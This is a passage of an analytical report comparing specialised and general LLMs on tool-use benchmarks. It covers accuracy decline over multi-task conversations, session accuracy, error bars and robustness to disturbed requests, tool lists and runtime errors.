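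The overlap is wider in the full results for all 57 models. Doubao-1.5-Thinking, a general reasoning model from ByteDance, keeps only 48% of its first-task accuracy, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning keeps 46%. All 11 specialised models keep a larger share. Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help. It raises Qwen3-32B's share from 58% to 62% but lowers Qwen3-8B's from 59% to 55%.

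Hammer2.1-1.5B keeps 94% of its accuracy, but it starts at 26.2%. It gets 96% of the no-tool tasks right and under 5% of the single-call tasks, so it is hardly calling tools. A quarter of the tasks need no tool, so a model that never called one could score about 25% at every position.

On the fourth task, ToolACE2-8B does about as well as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GPT-5, all of which are far larger or closed. It scores six points below GPT-4o and nine below o1.

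The *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* project page also lists 57 models. The newest general models in the full results, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025. Their successors may do better, but that is not certain, since GPT-5 scores lower than GPT-4o at every position.

### Three papers, largely one set of data

It would be easy to read these papers as three separate confirmations that accuracy falls as a conversation goes on. They aren't. In C³-Bench, with earlier calls shown, GPT-4o scores 72.66%, 55.08%, 46.09% and 45.70% on conversations of one, two, three and four tasks. In WildToolBench it scores exactly the same at positions one, two, three and four. So do all the other models whose results C³-Bench prints, 19 in total, at every position. (One C³-Bench row carries the name ToolACE2-8B, but its numbers are those of xLAM-2-70B in WildToolBench, so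 the label is evidently a slip.)

C³-Bench and WildToolBench must be reporting the same runs. Their 76 scores for nineteen models could not match to two decimals by chance, especially as the researchers ran the closed models on default settings, where answers vary from run to run. The sizes also fit, since stopping 256 four-task conversations after the first, second, third and fourth task gives 1,024 test cases, 256 of each length. C³-Bench's shorter conversations are therefore probably the openings of WildToolBench's longer ones.

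Multi-Mission Tool Bench is part of the same family. On every type of task, its scores for Mistral Large and Doubao-1.5-pro match those C³-Bench reports when earlier calls are hidden. C³-Bench also reprints Multi-Mission Tool Bench's table of errors for 14 models unchanged. All three papers use the same collection of about 1,600 tools and explain their scoring with the film presentation.

Some results did change between papers. DeepSeek-V3 got 22% of single-call tasks right in Multi-Mission Tool Bench and 59% in WildToolBench. Such a large difference suggests that the researchers changed the model version or how they ran it, and it shows how much a general model's score can depend on the set-up. The later papers add models and analyses, but the three papers count as one body of evidence for the decline, because any quirk in the conversations would affect them all.

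### What the decline can and can't reflect

In C³-Bench, Yu and colleagues supply the correct earlier turns so that one mistake doesn't cause another. A model attempting the fourth task is therefore given a conversation in which the first three were completed correctly, even if it would have failed them. The identical scores imply that WildToolBench also supplied correct earlier turns, at least for the 19 shared models.

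So accumulated errors can't explain the decline. Models get the fourth task wrong more often even when everything before it is right. In real use, a model has to build on its own earlier answers, some of them wrong, so its accuracy on later tasks could be lower than these figures. The tests don't measure how much lower, or whether specialised models would lose more accuracy from their own mistakes than general-purpose models would.

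Later requests are also harder to interpret, which adds to the effect of a longer conversation. Every task after the first leaves out something the model must find in an earlier turn, and references to distant turns occur mostly in the third and fourth tasks. The losses fit this pattern. GPT-4o loses 17.6 points between the first and second tasks, when it first has to look back, and only 0.4 between the third and fourth. DeepSeek-V3 loses 21.5 and 0.8 points over the same intervals. Because none of the later requests are self-contained, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss comes from each cause.

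A change in the mixture of tasks is an unlikely explanation. The counts suggest that each order of the four task types occurs once, so every type should appear equally often at every position.

### Calls in parallel, in sequence, or both

Tasks that need several tools are hard for every model. The researchers split them into parallel tasks, in which the calls don't depend on one another, sequential tasks, in which each call needs an earlier result, and mixed tasks such as the film presentation. In C³-Bench, dependencies between tools cost the models about 29 points on average. These are the WildToolBench accuracies for some of the same models, in per cent, with the optimal path rate for parallel and mixed tasks together:

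| Model | Type | Parallel | Sequential | Mixed | Optimal path rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE2-8B | Specialised | 47.8 | 31.3 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| xLAM-2-70B | Specialised | 49.7 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Watt-8B | Specialised | 44.6 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 29.5 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 33.1 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 54.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | General | 53.5 | 31.3 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
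| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 52.9 | 25.0 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | General | 43.3 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | General | 42.0 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 28.6 |

The sequential scores deserve little weight because the category seems to contain only 16 tasks, judging by the 6.25-point steps between scores. One more correct answer would double Watt-8B's score. The mixed category seems to contain about 84 tasks, since its scores move in steps of about 1.2 points.

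Watt-8B and Hammer2.1-7B do significantly worse than general models on multi-tool tasks, solving one and two of the mixed tasks respectively. Yu and colleagues conclude the same of specialised models as a group, but ToolACE2-8B is an exception. It is within about a point of GPT-4o on mixed tasks and level with it on sequential ones. Over all multi-tool tasks it scores 37.9%, ahead of GPT-5 at 34.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36.3%.

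Specialists differ more consistently in efficiency. xLAM-2-70B solves 49.7% of parallel tasks but takes a shortest route on only 26.8%, so it often makes calls one after another when it could have made them together. The user waits longer but still gets a correct result. Some general models do this too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 44% of the parallel tasks but never by a shortest route, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its inability to make parallel calls.

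### Information left in earlier turns

The later tasks depend on information from earlier turns in three ways. A request may leave something out, as when a user asks about the weather in New York and then adds, "How about traffic conditions?" It may use a word such as "its" for something mentioned earlier. Or the missing information may be more than two turns back.

The human editors created many of the hidden references. The language model that played the user tended to write complete requests, so after asking about Beijing it would ask, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" The editors shortened this to "How about Shanghai?"

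Models struggle most with tasks that depend on information from distant turns. When earlier calls are shown, the top general-purpose models get the most of these tasks right, with Gemini 2.0 Thinking at 46.4%, o1 at 45.8% and GPT-4o at 42.5%. The specialised models are clearly behind these three, with xLAM-2-70B at 38.0%, ToolACE2-8B at 36.3%, Hammer2.1-7B at 33.0% and Watt-8B at 29.1%. However, xLAM-2-70B is about level with GPT-4.1 (37.4%), and ToolACE2-8B beats Doubao-1.5-Thinking (32.4%).

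The papers seem to have swapped the labels for the other two kinds of hidden information, which makes those results harder to use. C³-Bench lists ToolACE2-8B's score of about 56% under omitted information, while WildToolBench lists it under words such as "its". Under either labelling, the specialist does considerably better when the information is nearby than when it is several turns away.

### Changes in the kind of task

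Yu and colleagues also find that both general and specialised models become less accurate the more often a conversation switches between kinds of task. In some cases, accuracy falls by as much as 30 points.

Two features of the design make that figure less secure than it looks. Three switches can only have happened by the fourth task, so part of the fall may simply be the decline by position, counted again. Grouping whole conversations by their number of switches would avoid this but leave very few without any. Of the 256 possible orders of four tasks, the number with $k$ switches is

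$$4\binom{3}{k}3^k,$$

which gives 4 orders with no switch, 36 with one, 108 with two and 108 with three. If each order occurs once, the group with no switches contains just four conversations.

C³-Bench takes a different approach. It compares each model's answers to the same tasks with earlier calls hidden and shown. Let $RW$ be the number of answers that go from right to wrong when the calls appear, $WR$ the number that go from wrong to right, and $\text{Acc}$ the accuracy with calls hidden. The measure of harm is

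$$\text{DDD} = \frac{RW}{WR} \times \frac{1}{\text{Acc}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 tasks right when earlier calls are hidden, and showing them makes 5 of those answers wrong and corrects 10 others. Its score is $\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{1}{0.5} = 1$. The formula divides by accuracy because a model with few right answers has few that can become wrong. If the score rises with the number of switches, earlier calls do more harm relative to the good they do as switches increase. Yu and colleagues find this pattern in 13 of the 19 models they examine, most strongly in the specialised ones. Within the same model family, versions that reason before answering are less sensitive.

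They suggest in the later paper that models tend to repeat what they did before, so a model that has just called a tool is likely to call another. In these tests the earlier calls come from the reference, so the model would be copying a pattern it can see rather than its own habit. The C³-Bench results by type of task support this explanation for specialists. When the earlier calls are shown, Watt-8B's accuracy rises from 41.0% to 61.7% on single-call tasks but falls from 92.2% to 78.1% on tasks that need no tool. xLAM-2-70B's accuracy likewise rises from 43.8% to 64.5% on single-call tasks and falls from 77.3% to 64.8% on tasks that need no tool.

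All nine general-purpose models with reported results get better at the no-tool tasks when they can see the earlier calls, with GPT-4o rising from 70.3% to 78.1%. Eight of the ten specialised models get worse, though ToolACE2-8B does so by less than a point. This is the clearest qualitative difference between the two classes in the three papers. It concerns how the models use earlier calls, so a test made of single requests can't reveal it.

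## Why can a good single-task score hide a multi-task weakness?

ToolACE2-8B gets the first task right in 185 of 256 WildToolBench conversations and GPT-4o in 186, so a test of only that task would show almost no difference between them. Yu and colleagues also measure session accuracy, the share of conversations in which a model gets every task right. ToolACE2-8B does this in 19 conversations and GPT-4o in 30. Other models that score between 69% and 73% on the first task get every task right in between 5.9% (Qwen2.5-32B) and 14.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of conversations.

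### Errors compound

Suppose a model gets the task at position $i$ right with probability $p_i$, and its errors are independent, so that success on one task has no bearing on success on another. The probability of getting all four right is then the product

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4.$$

For ToolACE2-8B, the product is 0.723 × 0.594 × 0.469 × 0.398 = 8.0%, and the observed session accuracy is 7.42%. For GPT-4o, the product is 0.727 × 0.551 × 0.461 × 0.457 = 8.4%, and the observed session accuracy is 11.72%.

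Much of the fall from 72% to about 8% occurs because ToolACE2-8B must get all four tasks in a conversation right. Even if it had kept its first-task accuracy throughout, it would have completed only $0.723^4$, or 27%, of the conversations. The rest of the fall comes from its lower accuracy on later tasks.

Compounding also stretches small differences near the top of a scale. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a run of steps a model can finish if its accuracy $p$ stays constant and it never recovers from a mistake. Setting $p^H = s$, the length $H$ at which it still succeeds with probability $s$ is

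$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s$ at one half, a model that is right 90% of the time manages about 7 steps, one at 95% about 14, and one at 99% about 69. Two models with nearly equal scores on an easy single-task test can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in the length of job they can finish. Sinha and colleagues mainly draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs. The formula is a baseline rather than a forecast, because they also find that real models don't keep a constant accuracy over long runs and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

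The product also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. The tasks in one conversation share a subject and a list of tools, so a model that misreads one tool's description may fail several of them. When errors cluster in the same conversations, more conversations have none, and session accuracy is higher than the product. It can't exceed the lowest of the four position accuracies, which is 39.8% for ToolACE2-8B. If errors were spread out so that every conversation contained at least one, session accuracy would be zero. ToolACE2-8B's four position scores are compatible with any session accuracy between zero and 39.8%.

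In practice, errors cluster slightly in the same conversations. Observed session accuracy is higher than the product for 15 of the 16 models in Yu and colleagues' main comparison, with averages of 9.7% and 7.7%. The exception is ToolACE2-8B. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because all the models answered the same 256 conversations and a handful of easy ones would raise every score.

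The mixture of task types probably doesn't cause the bunching. Models do far better on tasks that need no tool, so a conversation full of them would be easy throughout. But if each order of the four types occurs exactly once, as the counts suggest, the type at one position is unrelated to the type at the next, and the product formula still holds. Real users may well ask for similar things several times in a row, which would cause more bunching in their conversations than in these.

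Supplying correct earlier turns may inflate a model's accuracy on later tasks, but it should distort session accuracy much less. A session counts as correct only if the model gets every task right, and a model that has made no mistakes so far would have a history much like the supplied one.

### What an average loses

Task accuracy is the share of all individual tasks that a model gets right. ToolACE2-8B gets 559 of the 1,024 tasks right (54.59%) and GPT-4o gets 562 (54.88%), yet GPT-4o completes 11 more conversations.

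In an invented example, two models each face four conversations of four tasks and get eight of the 16 tasks right. The first gets every task right in two conversations and every task wrong in the other two. The second gets two tasks right in every conversation. Both have a task accuracy of 50%, but their session accuracy, the share of conversations with every task right, is 50% for the first and 0% for the second.

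How accuracy declines from one position to the next makes little difference here. For a given average, the product is largest when all four accuracies are equal. If each model kept its average accuracy at every position (54.6% for ToolACE2-8B), ToolACE2-8B's product would be 8.9% instead of 8.0%, and GPT-4o's would be 9.1% instead of 8.4%. Most of the gap between 19 and 30 must therefore come from how each model's right answers are distributed across conversations, and some of that may be luck.

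Two models can rank in opposite orders on task accuracy and session accuracy. o1 gets more tasks right than Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.8% against 56.3%) but completes fewer conversations (12.1% against 14.1%). xLAM-2-70B's task accuracy is six points lower than ToolACE2-8B's, but it completes one more conversation.

Whether task accuracy or session accuracy matters more depends on the use. Someone who asks a phone assistant for the weather and later for a song loses little if only one request fails, so task accuracy is a good enough measure. For a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a transfer on matching dates, session accuracy is closer to what the user cares about. But it gives a session with three of four tasks right the same score as one with none right, and it falls as conversations get longer, so it is only comparable between tests of the same length.

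### Marks for never calling a tool

An overall score also depends on which items are in the test. If a share $w_t$ of the items is of type $t$, and a model gets a proportion $a_t$ of them right, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_t w_t a_t.$$

In Yu and colleagues' tests, each of the four task types counts for a quarter of the score, so a model that never calls a tool can score about 25%.

One specialist came close to doing this. Yu and colleagues tested gorilla-openfunctions-v2, an older model from the Gorilla project, in Multi-Mission Tool Bench. The table compares it with the general model Doubao-1.5-pro. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

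| Type of task | gorilla-openfunctions-v2 | Doubao-1.5-pro |
|---|---|---|
| No tool needed | 90.63% | 25.78% |
| One call | 2.34% | 60.16% |
| Missing information | 4.30% | 5.86% |
| Several calls | about 3.5% | about 27% |
| All types, equal weights | about 25% | about 30% |

The two models look similarly weak in the bottom row, but Doubao can usually make a single call, while the Gorilla model almost never can. If three-quarters of the requests needed no tool, the Gorilla model would score about 69% overall and Doubao about 27%.

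Session accuracy is much harder to score on without calling tools. A model that never calls a tool can complete a conversation only if none of its four tasks needs one, which is true of one task order in 256. Hammer2.1-1.5B, which hardly calls tools, gets 25.9% of WildToolBench's tasks right but doesn't complete a single conversation.

The mix of task types matters for stronger models too. ToolACE2-8B and GPT-4o tie on task accuracy partly because their strengths cancel out. The specialist, ToolACE2-8B, scores higher on single calls (62.1% to 60.2%) and on tasks that need no tool (84.4% to 78.1%). GPT-4o scores higher on tasks that need several calls (41.8% to 37.9%) or lack some information (39.5% to 34.0%). ToolACE2-8B would lead by four points on a test split equally between single calls and no-tool tasks, but trail by nearly five on an equal split of the other two types.

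### What single-task tests leave out

A self-contained request doesn't require a model to refer back to anything earlier or follow a change of task. A single-task score can therefore estimate, at best, the first number in the product formula, but not the other three.

Even the multi-turn version of BFCL covers this only partly, according to Yu and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark. They put its coverage at 15.7% for related tasks and 39.7% for sequences of task types.

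WildToolBench prints the 39.7% under a heading about instruction transitions, so it is easy to misread as the share of requests that change type. The arithmetic supports the original definition, the share of possible task sequences that a benchmark covers. With four task types, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 possible sequences of one to four tasks, and 135 of them would be 39.7%. BFCL's first version has single requests of three types, so it would cover 3 of the 340 sequences, which matches its 0.9%.

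A sequence counts as covered whether it occurs once or 500 times, so the coverage figure doesn't show how often BFCL's conversations change direction. A benchmark with low coverage can also still be hard. BFCL's multi-turn items check whether a simulated system ends up in the right state, which Yu and colleagues' tests don't do. Yu and colleagues also chose the two measures for comparing benchmarks, and their own benchmark scores 100% on both.

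Still, the omission matters for ToolACE2-8B and GPT-4o. They differ by one conversation on the first task, the only standalone one, and by 15 on the fourth.

### Is 19 against 30 a real difference?

With only 256 conversations, chance can move a session score by several points. For an observed proportion $p$ from $n$ independent conversations, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

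which comes to 1.6 points for ToolACE2-8B's 7.42% and 2.0 points for GPT-4o's 11.72%. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 2.0^2}$, or about 2.6 points. The difference itself is 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 9.4. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

On this calculation, the evidence is weak that GPT-4o is better at completing whole conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size with separate samples, a tester would need about 730 conversations per model, nearly three times as many as WildToolBench has. How this pair was chosen also matters, because 57 models make 1,596 possible pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about 80 pairs would still look different at the usual 5% threshold.

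The two models didn't face separate samples, though. They had the same 256 conversations, and a comparison can make use of that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends looking at the difference on each question. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only GPT-4o completes conversation $i$, −1 if only ToolACE2-8B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The paired standard error, in the form that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes from Miller, is

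$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}.$$

When two models tend to succeed on the same conversations, most of the $d_i$ are zero and this is smaller than the unpaired figure. For ToolACE2-8B and GPT-4o, everything depends on how many conversations both models completed. That number could be anything from 0 to 19:

| Completed by both | Only by GPT-4o | Only by ToolACE2-8B | Standard error | 95% interval for GPT-4o's lead |
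|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 19 | 2.7 points | −1.0 to 9.6 |
| 2 | 28 | 17 | 2.6 points | −0.8 to 9.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 2.1 points | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| 19 | 11 | 0 | 1.3 points | 1.8 to 6.8 |

An overlap of two is about what chance would give, and it reproduces the unpaired result. If both models completed ten or more of the same conversations, the interval excludes zero, though a stricter exact test would require twelve. The overlap is likely to be more than two because a few conversations are probably easy for every model, but we can't tell how much more from the two percentages.

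The standard error of task accuracy depends on how far tasks in the same conversation succeed or fail together. Treating the thousand or so tasks as independent gives ToolACE2-8B's 54.6% a standard error of 1.6 points. But the tasks come in conversations of four. If all four always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 256 independent observations, and the standard error would double to 3.1 points. The true standard error lies between these figures, presumably nearer the lower one, because errors cluster only slightly within conversations. The correction can be larger in other designs. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites cases in which having several answers to the same question makes the correct standard error more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

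The pattern across models is harder to attribute to chance than the difference between this one pair. The four specialists in the main comparison complete 6.2% of conversations on average, compared with 9.8% for the five open general models and 11.6% for the seven closed ones. None of the 11 specialists in the full results exceeds 8.2%. But most of the specialists are much smaller than the top general models, so this doesn't yet show that specialisation causes the lower scores.

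### What a tester should report

Accuracy by task position shows whether a model gets less accurate as a conversation goes on, and accuracy by task type shows whether it scores points by never calling a tool. WildToolBench reports the two separately. Breaking accuracy down by position and type together would show whether a model gets worse at a particular type of task, such as single calls, later in a conversation. Each combination would have only about 64 tasks, with a standard error of around six points, so this breakdown would reveal only large effects.

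A report should give session accuracy and the number of tasks per conversation alongside these figures. The most useful addition is a paired interval for the difference between any two models that readers are likely to compare. Miller also recommends reporting how strongly the two models' scores correlate. For session accuracy, a tester can give the same information by counting the conversations that both models completed.

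Yu and colleagues give no margins of error in their results tables, but they have released the answers of all 57 models, and the *WildToolBench* project site shows them with a correctness label for each step. To check whether GPT-4o's lead over ToolACE2-8B, 30 conversations to 19, is real, readers can use those answers to count the conversations that appear in both totals.

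## Do specialised models hold up when requests, tool lists or tool results are disturbed?

WildToolBench's conversations are hard, but their tools work and their tool lists are sensible. In real use, people mistype, tool lists fill up with near-duplicates, and services time out. On single requests with disturbances like these, small specialised models mostly do a little better than the general models they were built from, while larger specialised models do no better than theirs. One model trained by imitation does far worse because it hardly ever recovers from a failed call.

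### Rephrased requests and longer tool lists

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, changed 200 single-turn BFCL items in two ways. First, they had Llama 3.1 70B reword each request without changing its meaning. One author checked 50 of the rewordings and found no change of meaning.

Second, they kept the original requests but added only related tools to the lists, which grew from an average of 2.7 tools to 5.6. For a question about the most points scored in one NBA game, the new list might also include a tool for career points.

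The drops below, in percentage points, come from the published accuracies.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, reworded request | Drop, longer tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.5% | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 16.0 | 5.5 |
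| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 13.5 | 2.0 |

(Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracies are identical to GPT-4o mini's, but the percentage losses printed beside them are smaller and don't fit. One set of figures must be a slip.)

Rewording requests seems to lower scores much more than adding tools does, but most of that drop comes from how the answers are scored. One original request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the scorer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request says "Miami,FL", so the models answer "Miami, FL", which the scorer rejects. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors were mismatched argument values like this one, and they blame the scoring for most of the failures. If 80% of Llama 3.1 70B's 14-point drop came from harmless mismatches, its real drop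 would be about three points. This is a rough figure, because some mismatches may be genuine mistakes.

The smaller drop from longer tool lists is harder to dismiss. When asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one model fetched the whole table, although another tool would have returned just the club's position. Other models made two calls where one was enough, or chose the right tool but gave it the wrong arguments. However, the numbers are small, and Qwen2.5-72B's one-point drop amounts to two requests out of 200.

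None of the nine models is specialised. Granite 3.1 8B Instruct is a general model, although it shares a name with IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling. It is the smallest of the open models and has the largest drop in both columns. Small models may be less robust, but this is only one model.

### Twenty-two disturbances in four groups

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared specialised models with their base counterparts in *AgentRobustBench*. They started with 199 single-turn tasks from existing tests of tool use: 74 from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from BFCL, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. They then disturbed these tasks in 22 ways to produce 3,522 more test items. For 18 of the 22 disturbances, they cite a bug report describing the same failure in real software. The evidence for the other four is less direct.

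They sort the disturbances into four groups, named after the parts of a standard mathematical model of decision-making.

Altered wording ("observation") covers typing errors, reworded requests, and reworded descriptions of tools or their inputs. For example, one request becomes "Find teh type of gene mutaiton", with similar typos in the rest of the sentence. The correct call stays the same.

The "action" disturbances add tools to a list that already contains the right one. Five of the six add a tool with the same name as the right one, but the extra tool may lack a description, have the wrong inputs, or both. In one example, a user wants to add a lunch to a calendar, and the list contains two tools named `AddAgenda`. The sixth disturbance adds tools that do related but different jobs.

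Misleading labels ("reward") concern cost and speed. The user adds "Please use a cost-effective option", and the tool list contains `AddAgenda` and a near-copy such as `AddAgenda_1`, each with its cost in the description. In some versions, the wrong tool's name suggests that it is cheap or fast but its description contradicts this, so a model that relies only on names will choose the wrong tool.

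For runtime errors ("transition"), the test program responds to the model's first call with an error message instead of a result, for example that the tool timed out. The model then gets one more turn. It receives full credit if it makes the correct call and none if it gives up or makes a wrong one.

For each group, Zhou and colleagues report how far a model's accuracy drops from its level on the 199 undisturbed tasks. Averaged over all 21 models, the drop is under 5 points for altered wording, about 40 for misleading labels and about 30 for runtime errors. For duplicate tools, it is mostly between 10 and 20 points.

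Each drop compares accuracy with and without a disturbance, but the two figures don't always cover the same tasks. Misleading labels make sense for only some of the 199 tasks, so that group has 696 items across six kinds of disturbance, an average of 116 per kind. The drops for misleading labels and duplicate tools therefore include any difference in difficulty between the tasks that remain and those left out.

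Of the 21 models, 12 are specialised by this report's definition, including two ToolRL-DR models that Zhou and colleagues trained on disturbed examples. The nine general models are six base counterparts of the specialised models, two other open models and OpenAI's o4-mini. The 21 do not include xLAM, ToolACE or Hammer, so the results may not apply to them, even though the ToolRL models were trained on examples from the datasets behind all three.

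### Specialised models beside their base counterparts

The table shows clean accuracy, overall accuracy on disturbed items, and the drop for each group. Accuracies are in per cent and drops in percentage points. ToolRL, LoopTool and MUA-RL are RL recipes, and the model marked SFT had only supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Wording | Duplicates | Labels | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
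| **Qwen2.5-1.5B (base)** | 57.3 | 36.7 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolRL | 70.4 | 43.2 | 3.3 | 17.4 | 48.1 | 37.9 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B (base)** | 51.8 | 34.1 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 37.2 | 17.4 |
| ToolRL | 62.8 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 17.1 | 46.3 | 29.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B (base)** | 60.8 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 40.4 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 59.8 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
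| **Qwen3-8B (base)** | 67.3 | 44.8 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 47.6 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 47.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| **Qwen3-14B (base)** | 74.9 | 52.9 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 47.0 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| **Qwen3-32B (base)** | 75.4 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 50.8 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
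| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 52.7 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |

These comparisons are fairly well controlled. Each specialist ran in the same mode as its base, and the scoring program accepts calls in several layouts, so a specialist gains less from having memorised one format. But the Qwen3 base models ran with reasoning switched off and might score higher with it on.

On disturbed items, all five RL-trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer score higher than their base models, by 1.4 to 6.5 points. This advantage disappears at 14 and 32 billion parameters: MUA-RL-14B scores 5.9 points lower than Qwen3-14B, and the three 32-billion-parameter models score within two points of one another.

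Some of these gaps are too small to rely on. The published 95% intervals for accuracy on disturbed items are about ±1.6 points. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, a difference of less than about 2.3 points could easily be chance. By that standard, the gain at 3 billion parameters on Qwen2.5 is indistinguishable from zero, and the gains of about three points at 8 billion are only slightly above the threshold.

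Even that standard is probably too lenient, because the intervals are calculated as if the 3,522 items were independent, but they are variations on 199 tasks. If all the versions of a task succeeded or failed together, the interval would be about ±7 points. But all the models faced the same items, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Zhou and colleagues mark paired tests in their main results only for their own two models. The most reliable RL results are the gains at 1.5 billion parameters and for Llama 3.2 3B, and the loss at 14 billion. The pattern by size is suggestive at best.

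The 14-billion-parameter pair is a real example of the problem with comparing drops that the first section described. MUA-RL-14B's accuracy drops less than Qwen3-14B's in all four groups, so it is more robust by that measure. But its accuracy is 12 points lower before any disturbance, and it is also lower on disturbed items.

The small specialists LoopTool-8B and MUA-RL-8B also score only about two to three points below o4-mini, a much better-known general model that gets 50.2% of the disturbed items right. But Qwen3-14B, with no specialist training, gets 52.9%.

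### How RL can raise accuracy and enlarge the drop

With Qwen2.5 at 3 billion parameters, RL raises accuracy on disturbed items from 39.0% to 40.4%. The overall drop from clean to disturbed accuracy also grows, from 21.8 to 23.4 points, because clean accuracy rises even more, by 3.0 points. The effect is stronger at 1.5 billion parameters, where clean accuracy rises by 13.1 points, accuracy on disturbed items rises by 6.5, and the drop grows by 6.6.

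An average over four groups can also conceal a loss in one of them. These are the accuracies of the three Qwen2.5-3B models, in per cent:

| Items | Number | Base | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 199 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 59.8 |
| Altered wording | 796 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Duplicate tools | 836 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| Misleading labels | 696 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 15.5 |
| Runtime errors | 1,194 | 37.1 | 32.3 | 2.1 |
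| All disturbed items | 3,522 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 26.7 |

After RL, the model handles duplicate tools much better, and altered wording and misleading labels slightly better. But its accuracy after runtime errors is almost five points lower than before RL, which cancels out much of the gain because these errors make up a third of the items. Since accuracy falls on these items, a higher starting point can't fully explain the larger drop.

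Compared with their bases, the other two ToolRL models also have larger runtime drops and slightly lower accuracy after an error. For the Qwen2.5-3B pair, the drop is 23.7 points before RL and 31.5 after it, each with an interval of about ±7. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 7.8-point difference has an interval from about −2 to 18, so this pair alone doesn't establish that RL makes the drop larger.

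Other RL recipes don't have the same effect. LoopTool's runtime drops are within two points of its base models' at both sizes. MUA-RL's drops are smaller than its base models' at all three sizes, and the 15.9-point difference at 32 billion parameters is too large to attribute to chance, given the published intervals. MUA-RL trains a model in multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, which may give it practice at continuing after something goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

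The result for SFT is much clearer. Its runtime drop is 34 points larger than the base model's, with an interval from about 24 to 44. Everywhere else it scores within two points of the base, so the training seems to have removed little except the ability to try again. But this is a single 3-billion-parameter model trained on one set of clean examples, and specialists trained by imitation may not all behave this way.

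### What a model does after an error

In one item, a user asks for an account balance and supplies the access token that the tool needs. ToolRL's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model makes the correct call, but the call times out. The model then asks the user for the token again, although it could have repeated the call.

The model failed on 808 of the 1,194 runtime items. In 47% of these failures it made no second call, and in the other 53% it made a wrong one, often the same call with a slightly altered argument. When the timeout recurred on each retry, up to three times in all, the share of tasks it recovered fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

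The scoring always counts a retry as the right response, which doesn't make sense for every error. When the service has rejected the user's credentials as invalid or expired, repeating the same call would achieve nothing, and a good assistant would tell the user about the problem. Qwen3-8B repeats the correct call in 66.8% of cases after a timeout, almost equal to its clean accuracy, but in only 3.5% after rejected credentials. For o4-mini, the figures are 62.3% and 9.5%. The low scores after rejected credentials may well reflect sound judgement.

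A similar objection applies when the user has exceeded a limit on calls per minute, since an immediate retry would probably fail. Without these two kinds of error, the runtime drops for Qwen2.5-3B are 14.8 points for the base model, 19.7 after RL and 57.2 after SFT. RL then appears to do less harm, but the SFT model's drop is as large as before. Even after a plain timeout, the SFT model recovers only 3.5% of the time.

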